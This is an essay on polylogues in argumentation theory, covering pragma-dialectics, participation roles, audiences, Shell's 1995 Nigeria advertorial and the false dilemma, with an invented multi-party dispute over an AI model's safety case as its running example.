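# Polylogues: argument among more than two parties, and what it means for disputes over AI safety claims

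## The two-party model of argument and the idea of a polylogue

A polylogue is an argument among three or more parties who defend distinct positions, as when a parliament splits three ways over a budget. The word combines the Greek *poly*, many, with *logos*, which covers speech, reason and argument. Theorists of argument use it to distinguish these arguments from dialogues, which most of their models describe. By a dialogue they usually mean an exchange between exactly two parties, one of whom defends a claim while the other doubts it.

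Philosophers, linguists, legal scholars, computer scientists and students of communication all work on argumentation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) notes. Some of them describe how people argue, while others try to say how people ought to argue. The two-party model matters most to the second group, who derive from it the rules they use to judge whether a move is fair or fallacious. When more than two parties join in, the model may be a harmless simplification, or it may lead to wrong verdicts about who has argued well. Researchers have reason to study polylogues because those verdicts may be wrong.

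*Argumentation in Complex Communication*, a book on polylogues by the philosopher Marcin Lewiński and the communication scholar Mark Aakhus, points out that the *dia* in "dialogue" is Greek for "through", though people easily mistake it for *di*, "two". A dialogue can therefore have more than two parties. Lewiński and Aakhus use the term "dyadic reduction" (a dyad is a pair) for the habit of treating a many-sided argument as an exchange between two parties.

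Lewiński had documented the habit some years earlier in *Monologue, dilogue or polylogue* (Lewiński and Blair, 2011), which consists of his main paper and a reply by the Canadian philosopher J. Anthony Blair. Lewiński quotes three definitions of dialogue from the literature, including one of Blair's own. Each refers to two people and allows for more only in brackets. Blair replies that a definition of the word "dialogue" cannot limit anyone's arguments to two parties. Any number of people can argue, he says, but each of them is for a given claim, against it or undecided. This is a strong reply, but it depends on everyone arguing about the same claim.

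### The critical discussion

Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, working in Amsterdam from around 1980, developed one of the most detailed versions of the two-party model. Their theory, pragma-dialectics, centres on an ideal they call a critical discussion, whose purpose is to resolve a difference of opinion on the merits, meaning by the quality of the reasons and without threats or appeals to pity. The discussion has two roles: the protagonist defends a standpoint (called a position in work on polylogues), and the antagonist doubts or rejects it. Other theorists call them the "proponent" and "opponent".

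Van Eemeren and Andone describe four stages in *Argumentation and communicative practices*, which even a very small argument can illustrate. In *Speech Act Pluralism in Argumentative Polylogues*, Lewiński (2021) quotes a small argument from the computer science literature in which Bob tells Wilma that Harry was in Dundee, Wilma asks how he knows, and Bob answers that he saw Harry.

In the confrontation stage, the difference of opinion becomes explicit when Bob asserts something and Wilma does not accept it. In the opening stage, they settle who will defend and who will question, and they identify what they both already take for granted. Some of these shared assumptions are substantive (Bob knows what Harry looks like) and some are procedural (an eyewitness report counts as a reason). Real arguers mostly leave this stage unspoken, so an analyst has to reconstruct it. In the argumentation stage,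 Bob gives his reason. Wilma may accept it, or she may ask how far away he was when he saw Harry, in which case Bob needs a reason for his reason and his case begins to branch. In the concluding stage, they determine whether Bob has defended his standpoint successfully. Wilma gives up her doubt if he has, and Bob retracts his standpoint if he has not. At any point, either may ask the other to explain what a word means.

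The burden of proof is the duty to defend a claim with reasons when someone challenges it. *I Don't Have Anything To Prove Here* (2002) takes the pragma-dialectical version of this rule from van Eemeren and Grootendorst: anyone who puts forward a standpoint must defend it on request. As long as Wilma only doubts that Harry was in Dundee, she has nothing to defend, and pragma-dialecticians call the dispute non-mixed. If she asserts that he was *not* in Dundee, she must defend that standpoint, and the dispute becomes mixed. A mixed dispute still has only two sides, and each must give its reasons to the other.

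The other notion is commitment, which is something a party has said or conceded and can be held to later. Once Bob has said that he saw Harry, Wilma may rely on it. If he then mentions that he spent the whole week in Glasgow, she can ask him to withdraw one statement or the other. The concessions both parties make in the opening stage form their common ground. Bob has to build his defence from these concessions, because a reason Wilma does not accept gives her no cause to change her mind.

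In this theory, a fallacy is any move that breaks a rule of the critical discussion and so hinders resolving the difference. The Freedom Rule, for instance, forbids either party to stop the other from advancing or doubting a standpoint. Declaring a topic off limits breaks this rule, as does attacking an opponent's integrity to exclude them from the discussion. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst offer the critical discussion as an ideal, not a description of how people talk. An analyst can use it to pick out the relevant moves in a messy exchange and then judge them.

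### Counting people and counting positions

The number of parties in an argument depends on whether one counts people or positions. The French linguist Catherine Kerbrat-Orecchioni (2004), in *Introducing polylogue*, counts people. She applies the term "polylogue" to any communicative situation that brings together several participants, meaning living individuals. Lewiński (2013), in *Polylogical fallacies*, counts positions, which are stated answers to the question in dispute. A party is whoever defends a position, so a group is a single party for as long as its members consistently argue for the same answer.

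If 120 members of a 200-member assembly speak for a bill and the other 80 speak against it, with no dissenters on either side, Kerbrat-Orecchioni would call the debate a very large polylogue. Lewiński would call it a two-party argument with many voices, and the critical discussion should handle it about as well as it handles Bob and Wilma. If ten of the 80 then break away to argue for a different bill, the number of parties rises from two to three, though the same people are in the chamber.

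A linguist who wants to know who speaks after whom, who interrupts and whom a remark is aimed at has to follow individuals, because 200 people take turns quite differently from two. Someone who wants to know whether a position has survived criticism can ignore how many people voiced the criticism. Counting positions is therefore better for judging arguments, and "polylogue" has that sense from here on. However, members of one party may back the same answer for conflicting reasons, and a count of positions does not show this until the party splits. Counting positions also has the odd consequence, which Lewiński accepts, that a single person weighing several options is engaged in an inner polylogue.

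Lewiński's simplest example shows how a third position can change an argument. Three people are choosing a flight from Lisbon to Windsor, Canada. A proposes American Airlines, which takes 16 hours and costs €800. B has found a British Airways flight that takes 14 hours for the same price. This settles the argument between the two of them, since B's flight is better by a standard that A has no reason to reject. Then C suggests Air Canada, which takes 12 hours and also costs €800. C's flight is two hours shorter than B's, so the reason that defeated A's proposal now defeats B's. In a two-party argument B has to be consistent towards A, but here B also has to accept what follows when anyone else uses B's reason.

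A defender of the two-party model can say that C has simply begun a second discussion, with B as the opponent, and that B loses it fairly. In so small a case, that may be the right description. But it means that the discussion between A and B settled less than it seemed to, because B's win over A was not a reason to buy B's ticket.

### Where the idea came from

The Australian logician Richard Sylvan appears to have been the first to propose a theory of polylogues for logic, in a 1985 paper dedicated to the memory of Charles Hamblin. Hamblin's book *Fallacies* (1970) had shown how to treat fallacies as breaches of the rules of a dialogue. Hamblin defined dialogue to allow any number of participants, but every system he built has two. Sylvan wanted a theory that covered any number. As Lewiński recounts, his polylogues have linguistic, logical, procedural and commitment rules, and their participants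 need not be persons. They could be computers in a network, or a committee of three men and a dog. A hermit reasoning alone is the limiting case. Sylvan thought Hamblin's rules resembled court procedure, whereas a polylogue would need something more like Robert's Rules of Order, the American manual for running assemblies. He suggested that a theory of fallacies could follow from his theory of polylogues, but he did not write one.

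A separate line of work begins with the Austrian philosopher Franz Martin Wimmer, who worried that philosophy tends to treat the European tradition as the only one. Wimmer (2007), in *Cultural Centrisms and Intercultural Polylogues in Philosophy*, sets out four models of influence among four traditions, A, B, C and D. In a monologue, A influences each of the others, but they don't influence A or one another. In an extended monologue, B also influences C. In dialogues, which vary in degree, some of the influence runs both ways. In a polylogue, every tradition influences every other.

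Wimmer's diagram of a polylogue has four participants and six two-way links. In general, *n* participants have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, so two have one, three have three, five have ten and ten have 45. The diagrams also show that a speaker who addresses three hostile factions at once is still giving a monologue if the factions never answer the speaker or each other. Wimmer offers the polylogue as an ideal to work towards, and does not suppose that any real conversation has all six links with equal force in each. He attaches a practical rule to it, which is not to expect a philosophical theory to be well founded if all its authors come from one cultural tradition.

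Kerbrat-Orecchioni's 2004 paper introduced a special issue of the *Journal of Pragmatics* and built on earlier studies of three-way conversation. That work found that three speakers, unlike two, do not alternate in a regular pattern. They seldom speak in a fixed order, and the possible sequences of turns are unlimited. She and her colleagues set out to describe such conversations and chose not to judge them.

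Lewiński, later joined by Aakhus, brought the descriptive and normative strands together. In *Argumentative Polylogues in a Dialectical Framework*, Lewiński and Aakhus (2014) examine how a two-party theorist could analyze an academic committee's argument over who should be researcher of the year. They find two methods, merging the positions into two camps and splitting the discussion into pairs, and conclude that argumentation theory needs a separate model for such cases. In 2017 they extended the analysis to the public controversy over fracking. Their book, published online in February 2023 with a print date of 2022, describes polylogues in terms of players, positions and places.

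In *Seeing Polylogue*, a chapter of the book, Lewiński and Aakhus (2022) treat the polylogue as the natural state of argument, which would make two-party argument a special case. They speak of managing disagreement, whereas pragma-dialecticians speak of resolving it. Another chapter, *Embracing Polylogue* (2022), lists eleven "polylogical facts" that bear on what is at stake when many parties argue. Arguments with many parties are clearly common, but counting them can't establish whether they need different rules.

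### Six assumptions

On the received view, as Lewiński and Aakhus summarise it, two parties trade reasons and criticisms on both sides of an issue, in one place and at one time, in order to resolve their disagreement, typically by one convincing the other. Four assumptions are visible in that summary. Two more come from the opening stage of the critical discussion, where the parties take on their duties and fix their common ground. Here are all six, in an order that starts with the participants and ends with their surroundings:

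1. There are two roles, and everyone outside them is neutral. Henry Prakken, who builds formal models of persuasion, makes this explicit in a passage that Lewiński quotes: apart from the proponent and the opponent of a claim, any remaining participants count as neutral towards it.

2. The question in dispute is a yes-or-no question. Either Harry was in Dundee or he was not, and so there are exactly two sides to take.

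3. The burden of proof has one recipient. Whoever asserts something owes a defence to the party who challenged it, and an answer that satisfies this party discharges the duty.

4. There is one shared record of commitments. What the parties grant each other at the start holds for the whole discussion, and later concessions go on the same record.

5. There is one outcome. The protagonist has either defended the standpoint or failed to, and the same result holds for everyone involved.

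6. The argument stays in one fixed place, under rules that do not change along the way.

These assumptions are best read as idealisations rather than beliefs about the world. Pragma-dialecticians know that arguments can involve many people, and they have ways of analysing disputes with several standpoints or several opponents. Lewiński grants in his 2011 paper that normative models propose ideal conditions and need not describe reality. Such an assumption is a problem only if it changes the verdict on some move, so that what is reasonable between two parties is unreasonable among more, or the reverse.

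### A dispute over one safety case

An invented dispute over a safety case illustrates the six. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It has a main claim, reasons for the claim and evidence for the reasons, so a theory of argument applies to it with little adjustment.

Suppose that a developer, D, wants to release an AI model, M, and writes a safety case for doing so. Its main claim is that M, with its safeguards on, gives novices no serious help with cyberattacks. The safeguards are whatever D has put in place to make M refuse harmful requests or to block its answers. Four others have something to say:

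- E, an independent evaluator, has tested M and suspends judgement. E thinks the results so far are compatible with the claim and also with its being false.
- R, a regulator, will accept only a monitored release, in which D keeps watch on how people use M and can step in.
- K, a critic, rejects the claim. In K's view novices can get serious help from M, safeguards or no safeguards.
- U, a group of security researchers, say that the safeguards are too strict, because M turns away people who are trying to defend their own systems.

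The critical discussion fits D and K well if we consider only those two. D asserts the claim, K denies it, each must give the other reasons, and they can start by agreeing on what "novice" and "serious help" mean. E also fits, though less neatly, because E doubts D's claim and K's denial equally and so is an antagonist to both. As long as E only doubts, E has no position to defend. But if someone asks why the test results settle nothing and E tries to show why, E then has a position to defend on the separate question of how much the evidence proves.

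R and U are harder to assign to a side. R could think D's claim is true and still insist on monitoring, in case someone later finds a way around the safeguards. U may also believe D's safety case and still object to the safeguards needed to make the claim true. Neither has to say yes or no to the question that divides D and K. Both are answering something more like "On what terms, if any, should D release M?" D's answer is "with the present safeguards", R's is "with monitoring" and U's is "with looser safeguards". K has not strictly given an answer, although anyone who thinks M helps novices attack computers will probably want D to hold it back.

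So the number of parties depends on the question. On the claim about novices, there are two positions, D's and K's, and E is undecided. On the terms of release, there are at least three positions, and four if K opposes release. The five participants form ten pairs, and several of these, such as R and U, disagree about the terms of release and can do so without discussing D's original claim.

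## Speakers, addressees, bystanders and audiences

The first of the six assumptions is that an argument has two roles and everyone outside them is neutral. This confuses a person's part in the talk with their view on the question. The assumption fits a juror listening to a cross-examination, who has no part in the talk and, ideally, no view of the verdict yet. The defendant's brother in the public gallery is just as silent, but he is not neutral. Sociologists and linguists have described in some detail the parts people can have in talk, and rhetoricians have studied speakers whose listeners want different things. Their work helps determine when an analyst can safely ignore a silent third person.

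### Who is listening

In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) says that most analysts take for granted a picture of talk in which two people are alone together, one speaks his own thoughts while the other listens, and they swap roles from time to time. Goffman grants that such pairs are common, but says that the words "speaker" and "hearer", which suit a pair perfectly, are too coarse for any other arrangement.

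He sorts hearers by whether they are "ratified", meaning that they have official standing as participants in the encounter, and by whether the speaker is addressing them. The speaker may address all the ratified hearers or, more often, one of them. The psychologist Herbert Clark (1996), in *Using language*, gives an example with four people. Alan asks Barbara whether she saw his dog run by. Connie is in the conversation with them, and Damon is within earshot. Barbara is the addressee. Connie is a side participant, which means that she is ratified but Alan is not addressing her. Damon is a bystander if he is openly present, and an eavesdropper if Alan does not know that he is listening.

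Alan has to make clear that he wants the answer from Barbara and make sure that Connie understands what he is asking. He has no such duty to Damon, and could even hide the subject from him by asking Barbara whether she had seen "you-know-what". None of this depends on who is paying attention, as Goffman points out, so it holds even if Barbara is distracted and Damon follows every word.

Clark holds that overhearers such as Damon have no rights or responsibilities in the conversation. This is ordinary manners when the question is about a dog, but it causes trouble in an argument, because an objection can be good whoever makes it. Suppose Alan tells Barbara that the dog can't have gone far, but Damon saw it jump into a van. Alan needs to hear from Damon more than from anyone else. The Freedom Rule of pragma-dialectics does not obviously help Damon, because it protects discussants from one another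 and so applies only once we know who the discussants are.

Listeners often join a conversation without asking permission. In *On the part of ratified participants*, the linguist Marta Dynel (2014) argues that a right to reply can't distinguish the addressee from other participants. A lecturer may expect no answer from the student she is addressing, and side participants are often free to respond, except in places like courts. Dynel takes her examples from the television series *House*. In one, a doctor explains a diagnosis to a father while his daughter, the patient, is in the room. She contradicts the doctor several times, although he is often speaking to her father, and she has as much right to do so as her father has. In the two-party model, she changes from an onlooker to an opponent the first time she contradicts him.

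### What speakers do to people they are not addressing

Clark and Thomas Carlson had argued in 1982, in *Hearers and Speech Acts*, that Alan's question performs two acts. He asks Barbara about the dog, and he informs both Barbara and Connie, as participants, that he is asking her. The same holds for assertions. In the dispute over the model M, suppose that the developer D tells the regulator R at a meeting that M gives novices no serious help with cyberattacks, while the evaluator E sits at the same table. D has made an assertion to R and has also informed E of it. If D later tells E something that conflicts with that assertion, E can object, even though D was addressing R when making it.

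The linguist Stephen Levinson (1988), in *Putting linguistics on a proper footing*, distinguished the person a speaker addresses from the person the message is meant for. Participants who are not addressed may be an "indirect target", if the message is meant for them, or part of the "audience". Goffman mentions lawyers who examine a witness before a jury. The lawyer questions the witness, but the people who have to believe the answers are the jury, who may not speak.

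Goffman also describes innuendo, in which a speaker addresses one person and slips in a deniable meaning, usually an insult, for another to catch. Suppose that the critic K is at the meeting too, and D remarks to R that serious people stopped worrying about novices long ago. The remark is a weak appeal to what other people think, but it is also an attack on K's credibility, which K may have no turn to answer. An analyst who assumes that everyone except D and R is neutral will miss the attack, and I think most people would call the resulting verdict too kind.

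Dynel goes further and counts a bystander as ratified whenever the speaker intends to communicate something to them. This works well for interpreting remarks, but it is a poor test of who may join an argument because it lets speakers choose their critics. If D wrote for R alone, K would have no standing, however good K's objections were.

### Who is speaking

Goffman also divides the speaker into three roles. The "animator" produces the sounds, the "author" chooses the words, and the "principal" is "someone who is committed to what the words say". In ordinary conversation one person usually fills all three. Clark gives an example in which different people fill them: a spokeswoman reads out a statement by the Secretary of State. She is the animator, the aide who wrote it is the author, and the Secretary is the principal. Institutions can also be principals. An employee may write the warning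 on a bottle of aspirin, but the drug company approves the wording and is responsible for it.

Anyone counting parties should therefore count principals. If twelve engineers draft D's safety case and an executive presents it, D is still one party. Conversely, Goffman notes that people in committees "change hats", so that the same person speaks for different groups at different times.

*Participation* (Charles Goodwin, 2004) lists a fourth element of Goffman's scheme, the "figure", a character in what the speaker says. Suppose D writes, truthfully, that E tested M and saw no novice get serious help. E is a figure in that sentence and D is its principal. A hasty reader will assume E is on D's side, although E has suspended judgement.

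Goodwin admires this analysis of the speaker but wants hearers to count as active participants, who shape what a speaker says as it is being said. For example, a speaker who sees a listener frown can change the end of the sentence. The same thing happens more slowly in written arguments, as when D rewrites a chapter because K has found a mistake in it.

### Audiences in rhetoric

Goffman observes that people listening to a speech from a platform, unlike people in a conversation, are supposed to think of replies but not say them. Rhetoricians have traditionally had this kind of listener in mind.

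*The New Rhetoric*, by Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca (published in French in 1958), defines an audience as everyone a speaker wants to influence by arguing. An audience may therefore include people who are not in the room and exclude some who are. A composite audience is one whose members differ in their loyalties and interests, like a parliament, and its speaker will usually need different arguments for different groups. The universal audience consists of all reasonable people, as the speaker imagines them. It serves as a standard because an argument that relies on a local prejudice would not convince it. But D and K will each imagine reasonable people differently, and each may feel sure of having convinced them. The composite audience comes closer to a polylogue, but its members do not answer the speaker or argue with one another.

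Pragma-dialecticians brought audiences into their theory in the 1990s through the idea of strategic manoeuvring. Van Eemeren and Andone explain that arguers want to win people over while staying within the rules of reasonable discussion, so they choose points, appeals and wording that suit the people they hope to reach. Van Eemeren distinguishes a primary audience, whom the arguer most wants to convince, from a secondary audience, whom the arguer may address mainly to reach the primary one. Candidates in a televised debate, for example, argue with each other to reach the voters. In his paper in Lewiński and Blair, Lewiński accepts this as a useful extension of the two-party model, but cautions that it can be hard to tell which audience is primary and that the third party may not stay quiet.

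Rudi Palmieri and Sabrina Mazzali-Lurati (2016), in *Multiple Audiences as Text Stakeholders*, combine Goffman's roles with the management concept of a stakeholder. *Stakeholders in promotional genres* (2013) defines the stakeholders of a text as people with an interest in its communicative success. For each group of readers, the analyst identifies their role, their interest, and the issue that interest raises for the writer. When one airline offers to buy another, as Ryanair did with Aer Lingus, shareholders will want to know whether the price is fair, staff whether they will keep their jobs, and regulators whether fares will rise. This is a clear improvement on treating readers as neutral, but the analyst can predict from a group's interest only which question it will ask, not which answer it will defend. The definition also fits hostile readers poorly, since they have an interest in the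 text failing.

### Shell in Nigeria

In November 1995 Royal Dutch Shell published "Clear thinking in troubled times", an advertorial (a paid advertisement written like an article), in major newspapers around the world. Nigeria's military government had just executed Ken Saro-Wiwa, a prominent dissident and environmental activist. Critics accused Shell of complicity in his death, of being too close to the regime, and of caring little for the environment or local communities. Several theorists have analysed Shell's text, and *Advancing Polylogical Analysis of Large-Scale Argumentation* (Aakhus and Lewiński, 2016) compares their readings before turning to fracking.

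Van Eemeren and Peter Houtlosser identified two opposing parties, Shell and the campaigners, and a third, the public, which was "supposedly neutral". Van Eemeren later called the public Shell's primary audience and the campaigners its secondary audience. On his reading, Shell answers the campaigners in front of the public, and takes care to separate the two groups so that it can treat the public as a possible ally. This explains why a company would pay to argue with people it has little hope of persuading. But when van Eemeren sets out the moves open to each side, he groups the public and the campaigners together as "Opponents", with Shell as the protagonist, so his analysis leaves out the separation he has just called crucial to Shell's strategy.

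The philosopher Christopher Tindale, who takes a rhetorical approach, added the business community and especially Shell's investors, whom he describes as sympathetic but concerned. Shell assumes throughout the text that it will stay in Nigeria. Tindale connects this assumption with the need to convince investors, on whom Shell's future there partly depends. Van Eemeren's reading leaves investors out entirely. Aakhus and Lewiński think Tindale sees the variety of readers better than van Eemeren does, but they object that he keeps to one text by one speaker and does not follow the exchange among all the other parties.

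Aakhus and Lewiński add Shell's competitors, the Nigerian government, the Ogoni communities affected by oil production, Saro-Wiwa's family as possible litigants, and the legal authorities in Nigeria and the Netherlands. They sort some of these groups by how each answers two questions.

| Group | Is Shell to blame? | What should Shell do? |
|---|---|---|
| Shell | No | Carry on much as before |
| Campaigners | Yes | Leave Nigeria |
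| Concerned investors | Perhaps undecided | Stay, but change how it does business |
| Some Nigerians | Yes | Stay, and serve citizens rather than the government |
| Competitors | They would rather it were not | Leave, and free up opportunities for them |

The competitors agree with Shell about blame, since someone might accuse them of similar practices, but they agree with the campaigners that Shell should leave. The Nigerians in the fourth row agree with the campaigners about blame but want Shell to stay, so no single division into two camps fits both columns.

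The table is less solid than it looks, however. Aakhus and Lewiński write that investors "would probably" favour some change and that competitors "might" be pleased to see Shell go. They infer these views from what each group had reason to think, and quote no one expressing them. This weakness is common in the field. Jens Kjeldsen (2016), in *Studying Rhetorical Audiences*, remarks that studies of actual audiences are rare in research on rhetoric and argumentation. The weakness also affects the number of parties, because an investor who reads the advertorial and simply sells her shares has not defended a position. It would be safer to say that Shell was writing for several possible parties, of whom at least the campaigners were already arguing.

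There is a good case for merging the opponents, and Aakhus and Lewiński accept much of it. They grant that two-party assumptions may be enough for judging a single argument or the manoeuvres of one arguer. The antagonist is a role, and anyone's doubts can fill it. To judge whether Shell gave good reasons for denying complicity, an analyst can list the doubts of campaigners, investors and the public together and check Shell's answers against the list, since it doesn't matter who had which doubt.

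The list is less useful for working out what a passage is meant to achieve. Shell's determination to stay in Nigeria may reassure an investor and confirm a campaigner's suspicions, and an analysis that merges the two into a single opponent cannot account for both reactions. Van Eemeren wanted to explain the strategic function of Shell's moves as well as their soundness. Aakhus and Lewiński are right to call the missing positions blind spots when the aim is to explain strategy.

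### The readers of a safety report

Suppose D publishes its safety case for M as a report addressed to R, who has to decide about the release. R is the primary audience and the reader D most needs to convince. R's role resembles a judge's, but R is not neutral, because R already holds that D should release M only with monitoring. This position doesn't make R an opponent of D's main claim, however.

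D does not address K, but a long chapter deals with K's published objections, which makes K an indirect target. K is also part of a "watchdog audience", a term from *Facing Multiple Audiences in Engineering and R&D Writing*, an ethnographic case study of engineers. Watchdog readers pay close attention to what passes between the author and the primary audience, and their motives are something the author has to keep in mind while writing for someone else.

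Some readers of the report may be planning attacks, so D leaves out the details of how testers got past the safeguards, much as Alan kept Damon from finding out about the dog. Withholding these details from eavesdroppers also prevents K from checking the tests, and may deprive readers like K of the evidence they need to object.

The role of the general public is harder to settle. Messerli describes a similar disagreement among theorists of fiction over whether readers and viewers are ratified participants or overhearers. D chose to publish, which is a good reason to call all its readers ratified. But a ratified reader does not automatically have a right to an answer. Goffman contrasts entertainments with trials, auctions and briefings, where the speaker's words commit some hearers, and those hearers have more right to speak than an ordinary audience. If R holds a public consultation on M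 and promises to consider every response, it gives members of the public a right of this kind.

The security researchers who make up U began as members of that public. A two-party analysis could ignore them while they were only reading the report for information. Then M refused to help one of them test her own company's server, and they asked D how often this happened. The question brought them into the argument, but only as doubters with nothing to defend. Later they wrote to R that D should loosen the safeguards for people protecting their own systems. That letter made them a party, because they were now defending an answer that D, R and K had not given, and anyone could ask them for their reasons. D did not have to address or reply to them first. D also could not have made them a party by writing that security researchers favour strict safeguards, because that would have made them figures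 in D's argument rather than principals of their own.

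## Yes-or-no questions, open questions and the false dilemma

The security researchers in U could give a new answer because the question about M's release has more than two possible answers. Whether M gives novices serious help with cyberattacks is a yes-or-no question, so a newcomer can only back one of the two answers or stay undecided. The two-party model assumes that every dispute is about a yes-or-no question.

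### Why dialectic has two sides

The assumption goes back to Aristotle. His *Topics* is a handbook for debates in which one person asks yes-or-no questions and another answers them. The questioner may ask "Is every pleasure a good?" but not "What is man?" To debate the second question, someone has to propose an answer first, which gives a question like "Is two-footed land animal the definition of human, or is it not?" Lewiński uses these passages to explain why classical dialectic has exactly two sides. Open questions belonged to the sciences or to rhetoric.

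The two answers to a yes-or-no question are contradictory, so exactly one is true. The answers to an open question are typically contrary, which means that at most one can be true and all the answers given may be false. The table compares the two answers to the question about novices with two answers to the question "On what terms, if any, should D release M?" A proposal counts as true here if it is the right thing to do.

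| First answer | Second answer | "M gives novices serious help" / "M does not" | "Release M with the present safeguards alone" / "Release M, but only with monitoring" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | Impossible | Impossible |
| True | False | Possible | Possible |
| False | True | Possible | Possible |
| False | False | Impossible | Possible |

The columns differ only in the last row. In both, if one answer is true, the other is false. Only the contradictory column also lets us infer that one answer is true because the other is false. If D's terms are wrong, R's may be wrong too, and the right answer may be U's looser safeguards, no release at all, or something nobody has proposed.

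Lewiński (2019), in *Argumentative Discussion*, cites the logician Gottlob Frege's remark that rejecting one answer to a yes-or-no question is the same act as accepting the other. Lewiński calls a proposition a "side" when people discuss it against its negation, and a "position" when they discuss it against contrary propositions. By these definitions, D takes a side against K about novices and holds a position against R and U about the terms of release.

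Open questions also differ in whether their possible answers are known in advance. Lewiński (2014), in *Practical reasoning in argumentative polylogues*, illustrates this with three questions about drinking. "Shall we take one more scotch or not?" has two answers. "Which drink from the list shall we take?" has several, all known in advance. "What shall we drink tonight?" has no fixed set of answers.

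How much an arguer gains by refuting a rival depends on the kind of question in dispute. If the question has two answers, refuting one establishes the other. If it has a closed list of *n* answers, one of which must be right, the arguer has to refute the other *n* − 1 to establish their own. If the list is open, no number of refutations is enough, because someone may always propose another answer. The arguer then needs reasons for their own position as well as reasons against the others.

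### Beating one rival

Lewiński's three travellers face an open question, since someone may always find another flight. Each of their flights costs €800, but A's takes 16 hours, B's 14 and C's 12. B's argument rules out A's flight for good, because nothing C says could make 16 hours better than 14. But it does not show that they should take B's flight, which C rules out by the same standard. Lewiński describes this as a shift from reciprocity, where B is accountable only to A, to transitivity, where B is also accountable to C.

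The example is easy because the flights tie on price. One option beats another if it is at least as good by every criterion and better by at least one, and C's flight beats both rivals in this way. If C's flight cost €1,000, it would still be better on time, but B's would be cheaper. B's argument against A would not help, because it covered only flights at the same price. The travellers would have to decide what two hours are worth to them. They should choose B's flight if the answer is €150 and C's if it is €250, but A's in neither case.

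Proposals for action usually involve more criteria than this. Lewiński borrows a list from the computer scientist Peter McBurney and colleagues that includes costs, benefits, feasibility, legal and ethical implications, timing and the chance of success. He recommends that the parties agree on criteria before comparing proposals, because comparing each pair by different criteria can produce circular results. In the dispute over M, R's terms probably catch more misuse than D's, while D's cost less to run. U's terms turn away fewer people who are defending their own systems. No proposal beats another by every criterion, so K cannot eliminate D's terms just by showing that monitoring would catch more attackers. K would also have to show that catching them is worth the cost.

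The parties must also decide whether they want the best proposal or one that is good enough. Lewiński's example is a flight from Madrid to Lisbon. A traveller looking for the cheapest ticket buys one from TAP for €129. A traveller who will accept anything under €150 can stop at the first such ticket they find, which is Iberia's at €149. A threshold turns the open question back into a series of yes-or-no questions, one for each ticket. This saves effort, but several proposals may pass, as both tickets do here, or none may. In either case, the parties can't decide what to do next from the yes-or-no answers alone.

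The difference matters for the principle in *Normative Evaluation of Polylogues* (Lewiński and Aakhus, 2022) that arguing for a position always means arguing against the positions incompatible with it. On this principle, an arguer has to defend a position as the best available. This suits the travellers who want the best flight, but it requires too much of D's safety case, which claims only that M is safe enough for a stated use. If R's rules require no more than that, D doesn't have to show that monitoring would be worse, but D does if R asks which terms would be best.

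### The false dilemma

An arguer creates a false dilemma by treating two of several possible answers as the only ones. Lewiński's main example is the Egyptian presidential election of 2012, the first free one after Hosni Mubarak's 30 years in power. The question was who should govern Egypt. Ahmed Shafiq, who had served in Mubarak's regime, said he represented the civil state and stability, and the Muslim Brotherhood represented a sectarian state and chaos. The Brotherhood's candidate, Mohamed Morsi, called himself the legitimate candidate of the revolution and promised to bring down a corrupt regime. Each spoke as though Egyptians who rejected his opponent had to choose him. But a third leading candidate, Hamdeen Sabahy, opposed both a return to Mubarak's system and the dominance of the Islamists.

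The candidates were divided over the place of religion in the state and the fate of the old regime. Morsi and Shafiq disagreed about both, which made their opposition look complete. But Sabahy shared Shafiq's secularism and Morsi's hostility to the regime.

Logicians locate the fault in a premise. Suppose that a supporter of Morsi argues as follows:

1. Either Morsi should govern or Shafiq should.
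2. Shafiq should not govern.
3. Therefore, Morsi should govern.

The argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are. But the first premise leaves out Sabahy. Once we add him, the premises support only the conclusion that Morsi or Sabahy should govern. The philosopher Taeda Tomić calls such an either-or premise an incomplete disjunction. An argument that rests on one is valid but unsound, because that premise is false.

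Conces and Walters (2023), in *Something Called the 'False Dilemma Fallacy' (FDF)*, argue that the fallacy is formal after all, because the conclusion no longer follows when we add the missing option. Tomić (2024), in *Is False Dilemma Really a Formal Fallacy?*, rightly replies that they have replaced the original argument with a different one, and that the same method could discredit any argument. For example, if rain or snow will cancel a match, and it is going to rain or snow, then the match is off. The conclusion no longer follows if we change the forecast to "rain, snow or sunshine", but that doesn't reveal a flaw in the form of the original argument.

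Tomić also points out that some false dilemmas offer a complete set of options but leave out something else. In her example, schools want to teach either emotional literacy or virtues. Teaching emotional literacy would cost a lot of money, and teaching virtues would mean changing many programmes, so either choice seems to have a serious drawback. The argument leaves out the good that such teaching might do by reducing suffering or aggression, and adding a third option would not fix that omission.

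Van Eemeren and Grootendorst explain the false dilemma as a confusion of contrary standpoints with contradictory ones. They discuss it together with the argument from ignorance, which treats a failure to prove a claim as proof that it is false. If Shafiq cannot prove that he should govern, Morsi's supporter first concludes that Shafiq should not, and then that Morsi should. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst therefore place the fallacy in the concluding stage of a critical discussion, where the arguer infers too much from a failed defence.

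Lewiński thinks the error occurs earlier, in the confrontation stage, when discussants put forward their standpoints. The options that the arguer ignores are such standpoints. He extends the Freedom Rule of pragma-dialectics so that all parties to a polylogue may advance their positions, including positions contrary to everyone else's. Anyone who cuts an open set of answers down to two may be breaking this rule. He offers the false dilemma as one of two fallacies that call for a theory of polylogues (the other involves attributing one opponent's view to another).

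The election fits Lewiński's account only loosely. Morsi and Shafiq did not prevent Sabahy from standing or speaking, though their way of talking may have made voters less likely to consider him. Lewiński also does not date the candidates' remarks, which matters because Sabahy was on the ballot for the first round in May but came third, leaving only Morsi and Shafiq in the June run-off. Telling voters that they had to choose one of those two was misleading before the first round. In June it accurately described the ballot, although voters could still abstain.

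### Does the fallacy need a theory of polylogues?

Cathal Woods, the conference commentator on Lewiński's paper, thought that explaining the false dilemma did not even require a theory of dialogue. He argued that evaluating an argument means checking its premises as well as its logic, and that a false dilemma's premises omit an option. Lewiński (2013) replied in *Response to my commentator* that checking premises is not a job for argumentation theory, unless it is to become a theory of all correct knowledge. He said he could spot fallacies in a nuclear physicist's paper but could hardly tell whether her specialised premises were complete.

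Woods is right about what makes the inference bad. An argument that considers three candidates and ignores a fourth has the same fault, and three parties arguing with one another could all accept it. But Lewiński's example of the physicist shows why it helps to let other parties speak. An outsider cannot tell whether the physicist's list of possible explanations is complete, whereas a rival physicist with another explanation can show that it is not. A rule that protects the rival's right to speak therefore helps people find the fallacy, though it does not define it.

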